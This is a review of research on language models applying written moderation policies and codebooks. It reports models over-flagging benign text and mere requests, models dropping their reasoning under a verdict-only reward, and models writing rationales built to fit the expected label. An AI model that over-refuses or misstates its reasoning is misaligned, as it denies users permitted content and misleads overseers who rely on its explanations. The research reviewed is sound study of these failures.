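Under the wording criterion, the models mostly flagged too much. At least one flagged "Life is a bitch but every dog has its day" and a complaint that a film was "a load of shite". The criterion exempts mild and incidental swearing, so the models seem to have applied their usual standard for toxicity instead of the stated one. Zhang and colleagues made the criterion more tolerant than the usual definitions of profanity partly to test for this.

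Under the other two criteria, whether the models flagged too much or too little depended on the texts. On Civil Comments, the models mostly missed violations. GPT-5.2 caught 33% of the comments labelled as showing harmful intent, and Gemini caught 25%. On ToxicChat, Gemini again missed most violations, while the other three models flagged too much.

Requests for harmful information explain some of the excess. The instructions criterion explicitly defines a text that only requests guidance as safe. Llama nevertheless flagged a user's question about how to kill a person and get away with it, which shows intent but contains no instructions. It also flagged a question about which piracy websites to avoid. This may be because developers train chat models to refuse requests for dangerous instructions, whether or not the requests themselves contain any. Many platforms would want to remove the question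 about killing anyway. But a platform that wants to remove only working instructions, perhaps because it sends threats to a different team, cannot rely on these models to distinguish instructions from requests for them.

### How far to trust machine-made labels

GPT-4.1 and a set of hand-written functions produced the "correct" verdicts, so a model that disagrees with them may be right. To check the verdicts, Zhang and colleagues asked five people with backgrounds in language technology to label 200 texts under each criterion, without seeing the machine's labels. The researchers deliberately included many texts on which the labels conflicted, especially for intent and instructions.

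| Criterion | Agreement between two people | Agreement between one person and the machine labels | Agreement between the majority and the machine labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive wording | 70% | 77% | 82% |
| Harmful intent | 71% | 80% | 84% |
| Usable instructions | 83% | 92% | 98% |

The machine labels seem to agree with people better than people agree with each other, but the two columns are not quite comparable. When two people labelled a text, "uncertain" from one of them counted as a disagreement, but Zhang and colleagues left out the texts a person was uncertain about when they compared that person with the machine.

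The majority figures are more useful for judging the main result. If 16% of the intent labels and 2% of the instructions labels are wrong, a model that followed both criteria perfectly would still match both labels on at least 82% of texts, so label errors of that size cannot reduce a good model's score to 17%. The error rate could be higher among the conflicting ToxicChat texts, since a wrong label can turn an agreeing pair into a conflicting one, but it would have to be much higher to account for the whole gap. Zhang and colleagues do not report agreement for those texts separately.

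They also repeated the analysis with more permissive and stricter thresholds in the label functions. On ToxicChat, the models still got only 4% to 15% of the conflicts between intent and instructions right, so the result does not depend on the exact thresholds. This check cannot detect a mistake in GPT-4.1's scores or in how the functions combine them.

Some of the labels look doubtful. One comment calls teachers "pawns of an organized leftist government group" and complains about homosexual activists. It scored 5 for harm, 4 for support and 1 for distance, just enough for the intent label. The criterion given to the models concerns authors who endorse or encourage "real-world sensitive behaviours". The comment is hostile but doesn't call on anyone to do anything, so a model that allowed it may have read the criterion correctly. Comments like this could account for some of the missed violations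 on Civil Comments.

The instructions function has a different weakness, because a text can meet it just by scoring high for vivid description. In principle, a survivor's detailed account of an assault could receive the label even though it contains no instructions. The 98% agreement suggests that such cases were rare, at least among the 200 texts.

The human annotators also had clearer instructions than the models. Their guidelines listed illegal, non-consensual, exploitative, abusive and harmful behaviour, explained how the criteria differ and gave worked examples, including the question about killing a person. The models received a few sentences about "sensitive behaviours", which could include legal sex between adults. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that better prompts might help, and say that they kept the criteria short because real policies often leave much to interpretation. Short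 criteria are reasonable for testing how models apply a vague policy, but they make it harder to say how much of the failure would remain with a precise one.

Some of the published figures also contradict each other. Gemini was right on 82% of ToxicChat texts under the wording criterion and 63% under the instructions criterion, so it must have been right under both on at least 45%. Its pair accuracy for these two criteria was 16% where the labels agree and 50% where they conflict. Overall pair accuracy can reach 45% only if the labels agree on fewer than a fifth of the texts. By the same arithmetic, Qwen's figures imply that the labels agree on more than a third. The labels do not depend on the model, so either a figure is wrong or Zhang and colleagues scored the two models on different texts. The figures for intent and instructions do not have this inconsistency.

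The exact percentages are therefore somewhat uncertain. There is stronger evidence that the models tend to treat intent and instructions as one thing, because this happens in all four models and on all four benchmarks, and some of the errors contradict a plain sentence in the criterion.

### Texts that break several rules, and rules that change with the setting

Dong, She and colleagues (2026), in *GMP*, tested more than 20 models on their two-part benchmark. In one part, a text can break several rules at once and the model has to name them all. In the other, the same texts appear under four sets of rules.

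The part on multiple violations contains 1,400 texts, 980 of them harmful, and 81% of the harmful ones have at least two of the 12 possible labels. The language model Grok 3 created many of these texts by merging shorter ones. Models did well on common violations and worse on rare ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro's micro-F1 was 0.79, but its macro-F1, which counts rare categories as much as common ones, was only 0.54. "Insult" applies to 575 texts and "drug abuse" to only 34, so a few errors can change a rare category's F1 a lot. Still, the gap between the two measures was similar in every model with published scores. On average, DeepSeek v3.1 found 86% of the labels that applied to a harmful text, and Gemini 2.5 Flash found 75%. The missed labels may not matter if a platform only needs to remove the text, but they do if it bases the penalty on them.

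The DECO study is closer to the part on changing rules. Each of its 2,000 texts appears under the rules of four imaginary platforms, and each platform allows anything its rules do not forbid.

| Setting | Forbidden |
|---|---|
| Comments on a news livestream | hate based on nationality, sexual orientation or religion; discrimination by social class; immoral behaviour |
| Live chat at an esports event | hate based on sexual orientation or religion; insults based on gender; discrimination against disabled people |
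| Reviews on a shopping site | insults of any kind; immoral behaviour; hate based on nationality or sexual orientation |
| Discussion on a coding site | prejudice based on gender or nationality; insults about appearance; hate of any kind |

Dong and colleagues tested language models in four settings with different rules. Calling another player an idiot is allowed in the esports chat, for example, but calling another customer an idiot in a shopping review is not. The models did only moderately well, with average F1 scores across the four settings of 0.60 for DeepSeek v3.1, 0.58 for Gemma 3 27B and 0.53 for Kimi K2. GPT-4.1's precision was 0.72 on the shopping reviews and 0.51 in the esports chat. Dong and colleagues conclude that offensive words trigger the models' safety training even when the rules permit those words.

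That may be true, but the drop in precision is weak evidence for it, because the shopping rules forbid much more than the esports rules do, and a higher base rate raises precision by itself. By the benchmark's counts, about 30% of the texts contain a general insult, which is only one of the things the shopping site forbids, while at most a quarter contain anything the esports rules forbid. Suppose a model catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 20% of permitted texts in both settings. If 45% of texts break the shopping rules and 20% break the esports rules, its precision will be 77% on the shopping site and 50% in the esports chat, although it follows both sets of rules equally well. Pair accuracy would avoid this problem. Dong and colleagues could compute it, since every text appears under all four sets of rules, but they report precision and F1 for each set separately.

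The labels raise a second difficulty. Three language models (DeepSeek v3.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o) assigned them, and human experts decided only when all three disagreed. Dong and colleagues then tested the same three models. Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek v3.1 had the highest micro-F1 on multiple violations among the six models for which the paper gives exact scores, which may be partly because they had helped assign the labels. Many verdicts also depend on fine distinctions between categories. An offensive remark about someone's nationality breaks the livestream rules if it counts as hate but not if it counts as an insult or as prejudice. A model that applies the rules faithfully but distinguishes these categories differently from the three labelling models will be marked wrong.

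Simple changes to the request brought small improvements at best. Adding two demonstrations raised average F1 on changing rules by 0.03 across six models, and by 0.07 on the coding site. Switching on written reasoning raised DeepSeek's F1 from 0.60 to 0.65 but lowered GLM-4.5's from 0.57 to 0.55. Reasoning made both models worse on multiple violations. Dong and colleagues recommend switching it off for rule-based moderation. That seems too general given the DeepSeek result, though reasoning also increased DeepSeek's average response time from 10 to 70 seconds.

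### Training a model on contradictory policies

If chat models default to a built-in idea of harm, developers can try to train them not to. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) describes a small open model built to apply any written policy. Chakrabarti and Willner had proposed policy-based classification in 2024, and their company, Zentropi, trained the model.

Each training example consists of a policy, a text and a label. The same text appears with policies that require opposite labels, so a model cannot label every example correctly without using the policy. For example, a post might violate a strict policy on hate speech but be allowed under a narrow policy that prohibits only threats. A model that has only learned what hate speech usually looks like will give the post the same label under both policies and get one wrong.

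Chakrabarti and colleagues wrote a moderate policy for each of seven areas: hate speech, sexual content, violent threats, harassment, self-harm, drug sales and toxicity. They then added four versions of each, from very permissive to very strict. In some areas they also made small changes to the definitions, such as removing one group from the list of protected groups. Each of those areas had about 15 to 25 policies in total.

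To label the texts, Chakrabarti and colleagues had a language model reword each policy. SafetyKit, a moderation tool that runs on GPT-4, then labelled the texts under both wordings, and people reviewed only the texts whose labels differed. The team revised the policy and repeated the process until the F1 between the two sets of labels was above 0.9. This is a sensible way to find ambiguous sentences. However, the team describes the threshold as agreement among human readers, while the procedure mostly measures how consistently one automated tool labels texts under two wordings. If SafetyKit misinterpreted both wordings in the same way, people would normally not review the error.

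They used the resulting data to fine-tune Gemma 2, an open model from Google with 9 billion parameters. Their evaluation covered all seven areas, but they give scores for only five. The table shows F1 in per cent.

| Test | CoPE | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, own test set | 91 | 87 | 73 |
| Toxicity, own test set | 90 | 75 | 49 |
| Sexual content, own test set | 89 | 82 | 64 |
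| Self-harm, own test set | 88 | 88 | 70 |
| Harassment, own test set | 73 | 30 | 50 |
| Hate speech, Ethos benchmark | 84 | 84 | 74 |

These are good results for a model that runs on a single graphics card and answers in under a fifth of a second, but the developers measured them themselves, and only for English. They held back some texts and policies from training, so CoPE had not seen the exact combinations in the test. However, the held-out policies were variations on the same moderate policies used in training, in the same format. The test therefore shows that CoPE can handle a new version of a familiar policy, but gives little idea of how it would handle a policy on a subject such as medical advice or spoilers.

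Ethos, a hate speech dataset from other researchers, is the only outside test with published scores, and CoPE no longer outscores GPT-4o on it. LlamaGuard 3 and ShieldGemma, two guard models with built-in definitions of hate speech, had F1 scores of 83 and 82, within two points of both CoPE and GPT-4o. Because a fixed definition works almost as well as a supplied policy on Ethos, these scores cannot show whether a model uses the policy it is given.

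The test with held-out policies could have shown this more directly, because it includes strict and permissive versions of the same rule. But Chakrabarti and colleagues report one F1 score per area and do not say how often CoPE's verdict on a text changed when it should have. They remark that the field has no established measure of how well a policy can steer a classifier. Pair accuracy could be one. Zhang and colleagues cite CoPE but did not test it.

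CoPE's developers also left out of its training data rules that require the model to infer an author's intentions, because human readers disagree too much about them. Other models handled this kind of rule worst. Leaving it out probably made the training labels more reliable, but many real policies on threats and harassment depend on intent.

### gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard also takes a policy with every request, but it writes out its reasoning about the policy before giving a verdict. Chakrabarti and colleagues list it with Granite Guardian and STAND-Guard among the systems that accept a policy as a prompt, but do not compare its accuracy with CoPE's. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Dong and colleagues tested it. Its ability to accept any policy does not show that its verdicts change correctly when the policy does.

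Dong and colleagues tested the general-purpose gpt-oss models but had to exclude them because they often returned no usable answer. On the texts with multiple violations, the 20-billion-parameter model failed to answer 92% of the time and the 120-billion-parameter model 58% of the time. The smaller model also failed on about 94% of the texts under the livestream, esports and shopping rules, compared with 33% under the coding site's rules. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard specifically to classify such material, so it may behave quite differently, but anyone using it for harmful content should still count missing answers as well as wrong ones.

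### Meta's study of reinforcement learning

Meta has tried a different kind of training, reinforcement learning. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained open Qwen models on three moderation tasks from Meta's platforms. Each request contains the policy, the content and sometimes account details, and the model has to reason through the policy step by step before it decides.

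Unlike ordinary fine-tuning, reinforcement learning has the model write several answers to the same request. A scoring procedure rewards each one, and training makes the better answers more likely. With $R_i$ for the reward of answer $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ for the average and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, the size of the push is approximately

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

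An answer with an above-average reward has a positive $A_i$ and becomes more likely. If all the answers earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that request.

At first, Liu and colleagues rewarded models mainly for reaching a final verdict that matched the label. The models soon stopped reasoning, and their explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, sometimes with nothing of substance before the verdict. The researchers then gave equal weight to four rewards: for the correct verdict, the correct format, an explanation of suitable length and the quality of the reasoning. They scored the reasoning against a checklist based on the policy, using either another language model or human annotations. On one task, adding the rewards for length and reasoning quality raised F1 from 0.49 to 0.61 in Qwen 3 8B and from 0.47 to 0.60 in Qwen 2.5 VL 7B. The confidence intervals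 overlap in both comparisons, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

The main advantage of reinforcement learning was that it needed few labels. Models trained this way on a few hundred examples often did as well as models trained by ordinary fine-tuning on tens of thousands. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues had a model answer each training example six times and kept only the 61 examples on which its answers differed. Training on these gave an F1 of 0.88, compared with 0.87 for the full set of 677.

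None of this shows that the models learned to apply a policy in general. Liu and colleagues trained and tested them on the same three tasks and report no test with a changed policy or one the models had not seen. Outsiders cannot repeat Meta's own measurements because the data are internal and the paper does not identify the tasks.

The study also gives a reason not to treat a model's explanation as proof that it followed the policy. A model given ordinary fine-tuning before reinforcement learning still wrote orderly explanations, but they contained more unsupported claims. Liu and colleagues describe these explanations as plausible rationales constructed to support the expected label. A moderator reading one would see the right policy and a tidy argument even if the model had reached its verdict another way.

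Written reasoning made the models' probabilities less useful too. Once the reasoning has reached a conclusion, the probability of the final answer is nearly always close to 0 or 1, so a platform cannot easily pick out the doubtful cases. On one task, a model could catch only 5% of violations at 90% precision. Liu and colleagues had it give a first verdict, answer a few specific questions about the content and then give a final verdict. With scores from this procedure, it caught 59% at the same precision.

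Meta's approach therefore makes retraining cheaper for a platform that changes its rules, but it does not provide a model that can apply a new rule from its text alone. According to Liu and colleagues, policy staff usually begin by labelling a few hundred examples, and expanding that set to a few thousand expert labels takes several months and costs at least ten times as much. If a few hundred are enough, a team could retrain its classifier soon after the policy changes, but it would have to do so for every change that matters.

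## Category names against written definitions

A request to a classifier usually gives each category a short name and a definition. The two normally lead to the same answer, so a correct answer does not show which one the model used. To find out, researchers pair each definition with a different name and leave the rest of the request unchanged.

Suppose the text is "The zip broke on the first day" and the model has to choose between two categories.

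| Category name | Definition in the ordinary request | Definition in the swapped request |
|---|---|---|
| positive | The reviewer is satisfied with the product. | The reviewer is dissatisfied with the product. |
| negative | The reviewer is dissatisfied with the product. | The reviewer is satisfied with the product. |

In the ordinary request, the model outputs "negative" whether it follows the name or the definition. In the swapped request, it outputs "positive" if it follows the definition and "negative" if it follows the name. A reply that is not on the list, such as "mixed", follows neither. When the list has three or more categories, a model can also follow neither by choosing a category whose name and definition both fail to fit the text.

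### Swapped codebooks in political science

Political scientists use codebooks to label news reports and party platforms, and projects define the same word differently. The Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, counts rallies in support of a person or issue as protests, but CAMEO, a scheme for recording political events, does not. A model that relied on the word "protest" instead of each project's definition would give both projects the same data.

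Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, proposed a set of tests for this problem and ran them on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with a codebook on political violence in Pakistan. Both models did worse when placeholders such as LABEL_1 replaced the category names, and also when the names were attached to other definitions. In another test, Halterman and Keith added a clause saying that a category does not apply if the document discusses an elephant, and added a remark about elephants to the document. To pass, a model had to classify the document correctly with neither addition, with each one alone, and with both. Both models did poorly. In one comparison of shortened codebooks, Mistral scored higher with only the category names than with names and definitions.

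A better codebook may not make models follow written definitions over category names. In *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, He, Brandt and colleagues (2026) asked four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters which of 15 actions, such as a threat, a protest or a concession, one political actor had directed at another. The models' average macro-F1 was 0.46 with category names alone and 0.63 with definitions, examples and rules for difficult cases. But when the researchers moved the names to other definitions, the weighted F1 (an average that counts common categories more) was 0.11 with a short codebook and 0.08 with the detailed one. The prompts may have caused part of this failure, because their instructions and output examples still used some of the original names.

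Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, also counted what the model did when it did not follow the definitions. Their three datasets were news reports of American protests, reports of political violence in Pakistan, and sentences from party platforms. For each dataset, they shuffled the category names ten times so that no definition kept its own name, and gave Mistral 7B the same 1,000 documents each time. The table shows the averages in per cent. The last column is the share of documents on which a random choice among the listed names would match the definition.

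| Dataset | Categories | Followed the definition | Kept the original name | Chose another category | No valid answer | Random match with the definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American protests | 8 | 10.8 | 55.8 | 32.4 | 1.1 | 12.5 |
| Violence in Pakistan | 12 | 12.9 | 20.9 | 65.3 | 0.9 | 8.3 |
| Party platforms | 49 | 3.2 | 30.3 | 57.9 | 8.6 | 2.0 |

Mistral followed the definitions about as often as a random choice would. Its weighted F1 with the unchanged codebooks was only between 0.40 and 0.66, so it would have made many errors even if it had applied the new definitions correctly. Those errors still leave much of the shortfall unexplained.

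The definitions did have some effect. On the Pakistani reports, Mistral had an F1 of 0.55 with the unchanged codebook but kept the original name only 21% of the time after the rearrangement. These are different measures, but the gap is large. The new definitions seem to have made the model give its old answers less often without getting it to give the new ones.

### What fine-tuning and demonstrations teach

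Mishra and colleagues then fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on the human labels from each dataset and repeated the test. Fine-tuning made all six models more accurate with the ordinary codebook. It also made them keep the original names more often when the definitions were moved to other names, by between 4.6 and 29.4 percentage points. Only Llama on the party platforms followed the definitions more often after fine-tuning, by 2.0 points. On the protest reports, both models followed them 3 to 4 points less often, and in the other three cases the change was too small to distinguish from zero.

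The likely reason is that a name always stood for the same category in the training data. A model could do well by learning which texts receive which name, and checking the definition would not have helped. Halterman and Keith raised Mistral's F1 on the Pakistani reports from 0.53 to 0.82 by fine-tuning it with the codebook in every training prompt. That gain does not show that the model will follow a revised codebook. CoPE's developers tried to prevent this shortcut by training on the same text under contradictory policies, but Mishra and colleagues did not test a model trained that way.

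Demonstrations changed the models' behaviour much more than definitions did. For each document, Mishra and colleagues added the 8 to 20 most similar labelled training texts to the prompt. When the definitions had new names but the demonstrations kept the old ones, Mistral's F1 against the new mapping was between 0.021 and 0.025. When the demonstrations also used the new names, it rose to between 0.49 and 0.70.

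A correct codebook protected against wrongly labelled demonstrations much better on party platforms than on the Pakistani reports. In another experiment, the researchers swapped two category names in the demonstrations and counted how many of the model's verdicts on those categories switched. Without a codebook, Llama 3.3 70B switched 71% of these verdicts on party platforms and 89% on the Pakistani reports. With the original codebook, it switched 9% and 79%.

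The language model contributed little to the gains from demonstrations. A program that gave each document the most common label among its demonstrations achieved 74% to 93% of Mistral's improvement on the two datasets where demonstrations helped most. This fits Mazzoni and Failla's results for Jev with arbitrary codes in place of policies.

### Deleting definitions and renaming options

A less drastic test is to delete the definitions and see how accuracy changes. Azizi and colleagues did this with four open typed decision models, three from the LAYA family and one called VON. They pooled 833 texts from three tasks. Of these, 500 were film-review sentences to classify as positive or negative, and the rest tested whether one statement follows from another. The table gives accuracy in per cent for VON and for the LAYA model they examined most closely.

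| What the request contained | LAYA | VON |
|---|---|---|
| Names and definitions | 84.9 | 85.1 |
| Names only | 85.6 | 51.0 |
| Definitions, with letters as names | 79.7 | 85.1 |
| Letters only | 56.9 | 51.0 |
| Names attached to the wrong definitions | 13.6 | 85.1 |

LAYA was no less accurate without the definitions. It could use them, since it reached 79.7% when they were its only source of information, but it hardly did so when it also had meaningful names. When the names were paired with the wrong definitions, it got about 113 of the 833 texts right. Even if all 113 were among the 500 film-review sentences, it followed the definition on at most 23% of those sentences and the name on the rest.

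On tasks like these, ignoring the definitions does little harm, because the model can infer the task from the words "positive" and "negative". Azizi and colleagues therefore built PolicyBench, a set of invented customer-support tickets in which only the definitions contain the rule. One rule is to escalate a ticket if the customer is on the Enterprise plan and asks for a refund. The model has to choose between "escalate" and "hold", and it can't infer the rule from those words. A moderation request with the options "flag" and "allow" has the same form.

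With the same rule and model, LAYA got 74.2% of 3,500 PolicyBench decisions right when the options had meaningful names and 89.3% when they were called A and B. Adding an instruction to ignore the names and use the definitions raised accuracy by only 1.4 points.

The names do not always shift verdicts in a predictable direction. Swapping "escalate" and "hold" raised this LAYA model's accuracy from 74.2% to 83.6% but lowered another LAYA model's from 79.1% to 53.0%. Azizi and colleagues think each word's effect on verdicts depends on the policy. Comparing the names with neutral letters therefore measures name bias better than swapping them does.

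A platform that sends only the least confident cases to human reviewers would miss most of the errors that occur when a category's name conflicts with its definition. On the three pooled tasks, LAYA's confidence ranked right verdicts above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.81 when names and definitions matched. When they conflicted, the AUROC fell to 0.24, so wrong verdicts tended to have higher confidence than right ones.

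### How the name affects the verdict

Category names do not affect VON's classifications because its software leaves them out of the text that the model reads. The software uses names to look up definitions and report answers. LAYA's software writes each option as the name, a colon and the definition.

Azizi and colleagues changed whether each system's input included the category names. When they removed the names from LAYA's input, the wording of the names no longer affected its accuracy. When they added names to VON's input, its accuracy on the pooled tasks with mismatched names fell from 85.1% to 22.8%. The models' weights and scoring method stayed the same, so the change in input must have caused the change in behaviour.

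Sun and Xu (2026), in *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free*, emphasise how a typed decision model calculates its scores. They gave Jev and two open models business decisions, such as whether an invoice matches the order and delivery records, with a definition for each answer. In one open model, swapping the definitions of "no" and "yes" changed 77% of 1,200 verdicts. Its AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.23, which means it ranked most cases in reverse order rather than at random. Swapping the definitions of "0" and "1" changed only 6.5% of verdicts.

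That model scores each option at a single marker token. The other open model averages over all the tokens in the name and definition, which could give a one-word name less weight. On a larger set of 1,800 decisions, swapping the definitions of "no" and "yes" changed 80.5% of the first model's verdicts and 19.5% of the second's. Sun and Xu take this as evidence that the scoring method determines the size of the effect.

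Their comparison cannot establish this, because the two models also differ in underlying language model and training. One result also fits the explanation poorly. In the model that averages, swapping the definitions of "A" and "B" changed 26% of verdicts, more than swapping those of "no" and "yes", although a single letter should be diluted at least as much as a short word.

Azizi and colleagues have stronger evidence that the scoring method is not the basic cause. Their altered LAYA models kept the same scoring method but no longer showed the effect. They also found the effect in ordinary language models, which have no special decision layer. Replacing the option names with letters raised Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on PolicyBench from 78.9% to 90.9% when the model's answer was the option it gave the highest probability. Mistral 7B gained 15 points.

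The two explanations are partly compatible. A category name can influence the model only if it is in the input, but the scoring method may still affect how strongly it does so.

The effect also appears in Jev. Sun and Xu found that swapping the definitions of "no" and "yes" changed 32.5% of its verdicts and lowered its balanced accuracy from 71% to 52%. The same swap with neutral names changed about 2% of verdicts. Repeating an identical request changed at most 1.3%, so random variation explains very little of the difference. The names evidently reach the model in some form.

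### Whether a swapped request is a fair test

A person who read "positive: the reviewer is dissatisfied" would probably suspect a typo. The model has received contradictory information, so following the definition may not be the only reasonable response. Human coders might make many errors on such requests too, and He and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check.

The swap results should not be read as error rates for ordinary use, because a model that fails when "positive" means "dissatisfied" may still follow a policy whose definitions roughly match their names. Mishra and colleagues describe their rearrangements as a diagnostic tool and point out that they test whether a model accepts a new link between names and definitions, not whether it learns a new boundary between categories.

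The objection does not apply to the tests with neutral names. A request that calls its options A and B contains no contradiction, and neither does a PolicyBench request that attaches "escalate" to the rule for escalation. Yet changing from neutral names to matching ones raised LAYA's accuracy by 15 points. Deleting the definitions doesn't create a contradiction either, so the objection doesn't apply to those tests.

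Smaller conflicts between a name and its definition also occur in real codebooks. The party-platform codebook's definition of WELFARE_POSITIVE excludes education, but Halterman and Keith found that Mistral still assigned that category to a sentence supporting more money for schools, while suggesting an education category as an alternative. Moderation policies can create the same problem when they define "harassment" or "hate" more narrowly than everyday usage does. The swap experiments show that names can override definitions, but the tests with neutral names give a better idea of how much this lowers accuracy in practice.

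### Larger models and chat models

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues studied conflicts between names and instructions by flipping the labels in demonstrations. In a sentiment task, for example, every positive review in the prompt is labeled "negative" and every negative one "positive". They found that large models could adopt the flipped labels, so their accuracy against the true labels fell well below 50%. Small models mostly kept to the usual meanings.

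Training mattered as well as size. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that instruction tuning, which trains a language model to follow instructions, weakened the ability to follow flipped labels. Further training on examples with arbitrary symbols as labels restored some of that ability, even though it included no flipped labels.

Later experiments with small models have had mixed results. Sun and Xu cite work by Krishna Kumar (2025) in which eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters never adopted a flipped mapping from their demonstrations. In experiments by Mishra and colleagues, however, Mistral 7B often adopted new names from demonstrations. The results may differ because Mistral's demonstrations closely resembled the document to be classified, or because the names of political events are not simple opposites like "positive" and "negative".

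Mishra and colleagues tested Mistral 7B and Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model in their study, on 200 documents per dataset under one complete rearrangement. The figures are percentages.

| Dataset | Mistral 7B, followed the definition | Llama 3.3 70B, followed the definition | Mistral 7B, kept the original name | Llama 3.3 70B, kept the original name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American protests | 16.5 | 24.5 | 56.0 | 57.0 |
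| Violence in Pakistan | 6.0 | 24.5 | 15.5 | 45.0 |
| Party platforms | 3.0 | 0.0 | 28.5 | 49.5 |

The larger model followed the definitions more often on two datasets, but on every dataset it kept the original name about twice as often as it followed the definition, or more. The exact figures are unreliable because they come from a single rearrangement. In the main test, Mistral's results for following definitions on the Pakistani reports had a standard deviation of 6.5 points across the ten rearrangements.

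Llama 3.3 70B did much better with a simpler change. Mishra and colleagues swapped only the names "assassination" and "terrorism" in the codebook on Pakistan and supplied no demonstrations. Llama's F1, scored against the swapped names, was 0.56, down from 0.70 with the original codebook. Mistral's fell from 0.55 to 0.25. About half of the documents belonged to these two categories, so Llama must have applied the swapped names to many of them.

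How the model answers may also matter. Azizi and colleagues found that replacing meaningful names with letters raised Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on PolicyBench by 12 points when the model chose the most probable name, but by only 2 points, from 93.0% to 95.1%, when it wrote its answer. With written answers, attaching names to the wrong definitions still reduced accuracy to 79.3%. In the study by He and colleagues, asking the models to reason step by step raised F1 on the swapped codebook from 0.08 to 0.15, which is still very low.

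Frontier chat models may follow definitions more often than these open models, because they are much larger and usually write their answers, often after reasoning. He and colleagues also warn that larger models may behave differently from theirs. But the problem may persist. Jev, a current commercial product, changed a third of its verdicts when the definitions of "yes" and "no" were swapped. In the DECO study, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro often gave the same verdict under two criteria that required different ones. That experiment did not vary the category names, so it shows only that strong chat models can also fail to follow a written rule.

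### A test for any model

Users can check their own model without labelled data. Azizi and colleagues recommend asking the same question twice with the same definitions, once with the usual names and once with neutral ones such as A and B. If the probabilities differ, the names are affecting the verdict. If a chat model returns only a verdict, the user would have to compare the two versions on a batch of texts. Repeating some identical requests would also show how much the verdicts vary when the names stay the same.

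If the category names matter, replacing them with letters is the simplest remedy, but it can lower accuracy. On the pooled sentiment and inference tasks, letters lowered LAYA's accuracy by 5 points because the usual names were informative. When Sun and Xu tried letters on 683 questions with 3 to 16 options, one open model's accuracy fell from 56% to 28%. A team should therefore compare names and letters on some labelled texts before changing a live system.

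Some teams need to keep meaningful names. They can correct for the model's general preference by sending the same request with an empty text and dividing the probabilities. With $p(o \mid s)$ for the probability of option $o$ given the text $s$, and $p(o \mid \varnothing)$ for its probability given no text:

$$\tilde p(o \mid s) \propto \frac{p(o \mid s)}{p(o \mid \varnothing)}$$

Suppose a model gives "escalate" a probability of 0.6 for a ticket but 0.8 when there is no ticket. Dividing each label's probability with the ticket by its probability without one gives 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 for "escalate" and 0.4/0.2 = 2 for "hold", so the corrected verdict is "hold". Azizi and colleagues found that this correction raised LAYA's accuracy on PolicyBench by 4 points with the usual names. It reduced VON's accuracy to 50%, the level of guessing, because VON's answer to an empty text depends entirely on the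 definitions, and the division removed information needed for the classification.

Another option is to run both versions and send the disagreements to a person. For LAYA, the versions disagreed on 19% of PolicyBench decisions. Setting those aside raised accuracy from 74.2% to 89.2%.

VON gave identical answers whatever the categories were called, but it still misread negated questions. When Azizi and colleagues put "Is it false that" in front of yes/no questions, its probabilities hardly changed, so its accuracy fell from 74% to 26%. The three LAYA models failed in the same way, and adding a sentence that told them to pay attention to the negation made no difference.

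## Repeated and reworded requests, and the effect on counts

The verdict on a post should stay the same when a team renames a category, rewords its policy, reorders the options, asks for another output format, moves to a new version of the model or sends the same request twice. Yet any of these can change some verdicts. A platform then treats identical posts differently, and a researcher who counts posts may mistake a change in the prompt for a change in what people write.

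### The same request twice

At a temperature of zero, a language model always picks the most probable next token, so identical requests should get identical answers. They sometimes don't, because graphics cards can round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the resulting differences in token probabilities on several types of card and found them negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1, but considerable for tokens between 0.2 and 0.8. Repeating a request should therefore mainly change verdicts that were already close. A model that reasons in writing may also make many close choices between tokens before reaching a verdict.

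Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, asked five models to judge from transcripts whether AI agents had broken a written safety policy. Two runs of the same request at temperature zero disagreed on 0.7% of transcripts for Claude Haiku 4.5 and on 6.8% for GPT-5.4-mini. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a security survey of add-on files for AI agents, reports that 11 of 200 labels (5.5%) changed on a second run and 18 (9%) changed under a reworded prompt. The small open models that Hu tested were steadier, with a standard deviation in error rate of at most 1.2 points across three random seeds.

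### Rewording the policy

To measure the effect of wording, researchers have to subtract the changes that repetition alone would cause. Weng and colleagues rewrote their safety policy in several ways and had three people check that each rewrite kept the same meaning, including the exceptions and threshold. They also replaced a strict version of the policy with a lenient one, which should change verdicts. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that changed. The three middle columns show the change beyond that caused by repetition, so a negative figure means that rewording changed fewer verdicts than repetition did.

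| Model | Same request repeated | Sentences restructured | Synonyms substituted | Exceptions moved to the front | Strict policy made lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8 | 1.3 | −0.6 | 2.7 | 61.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7 | 3.5 | 1.1 | 6.4 | 32.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.0 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 9.1 | 70.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1 | 10.4 | 5.8 | 6.6 | 35.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3 | 0.0 | −1.5 | −0.8 | 59.0 |

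Weng and colleagues' figures suggest that the models react more strongly to meaningful changes than to meaningless ones, although they conclude that the two effects are about equal. The lenient policy changed between a third and two thirds of verdicts, nearly all of them from "unsafe" to "safe", while no equivalent rewrite changed more than about 10% beyond what repeating the same request changed. GPT-5.6 Sol, the only frontier model in the test, was not sensitive to the rewrites. Weng and colleagues still rate it "fragile" because 31% of its changed verdicts concerned clear cases under equivalent policies, but that probably reflects variation between runs.

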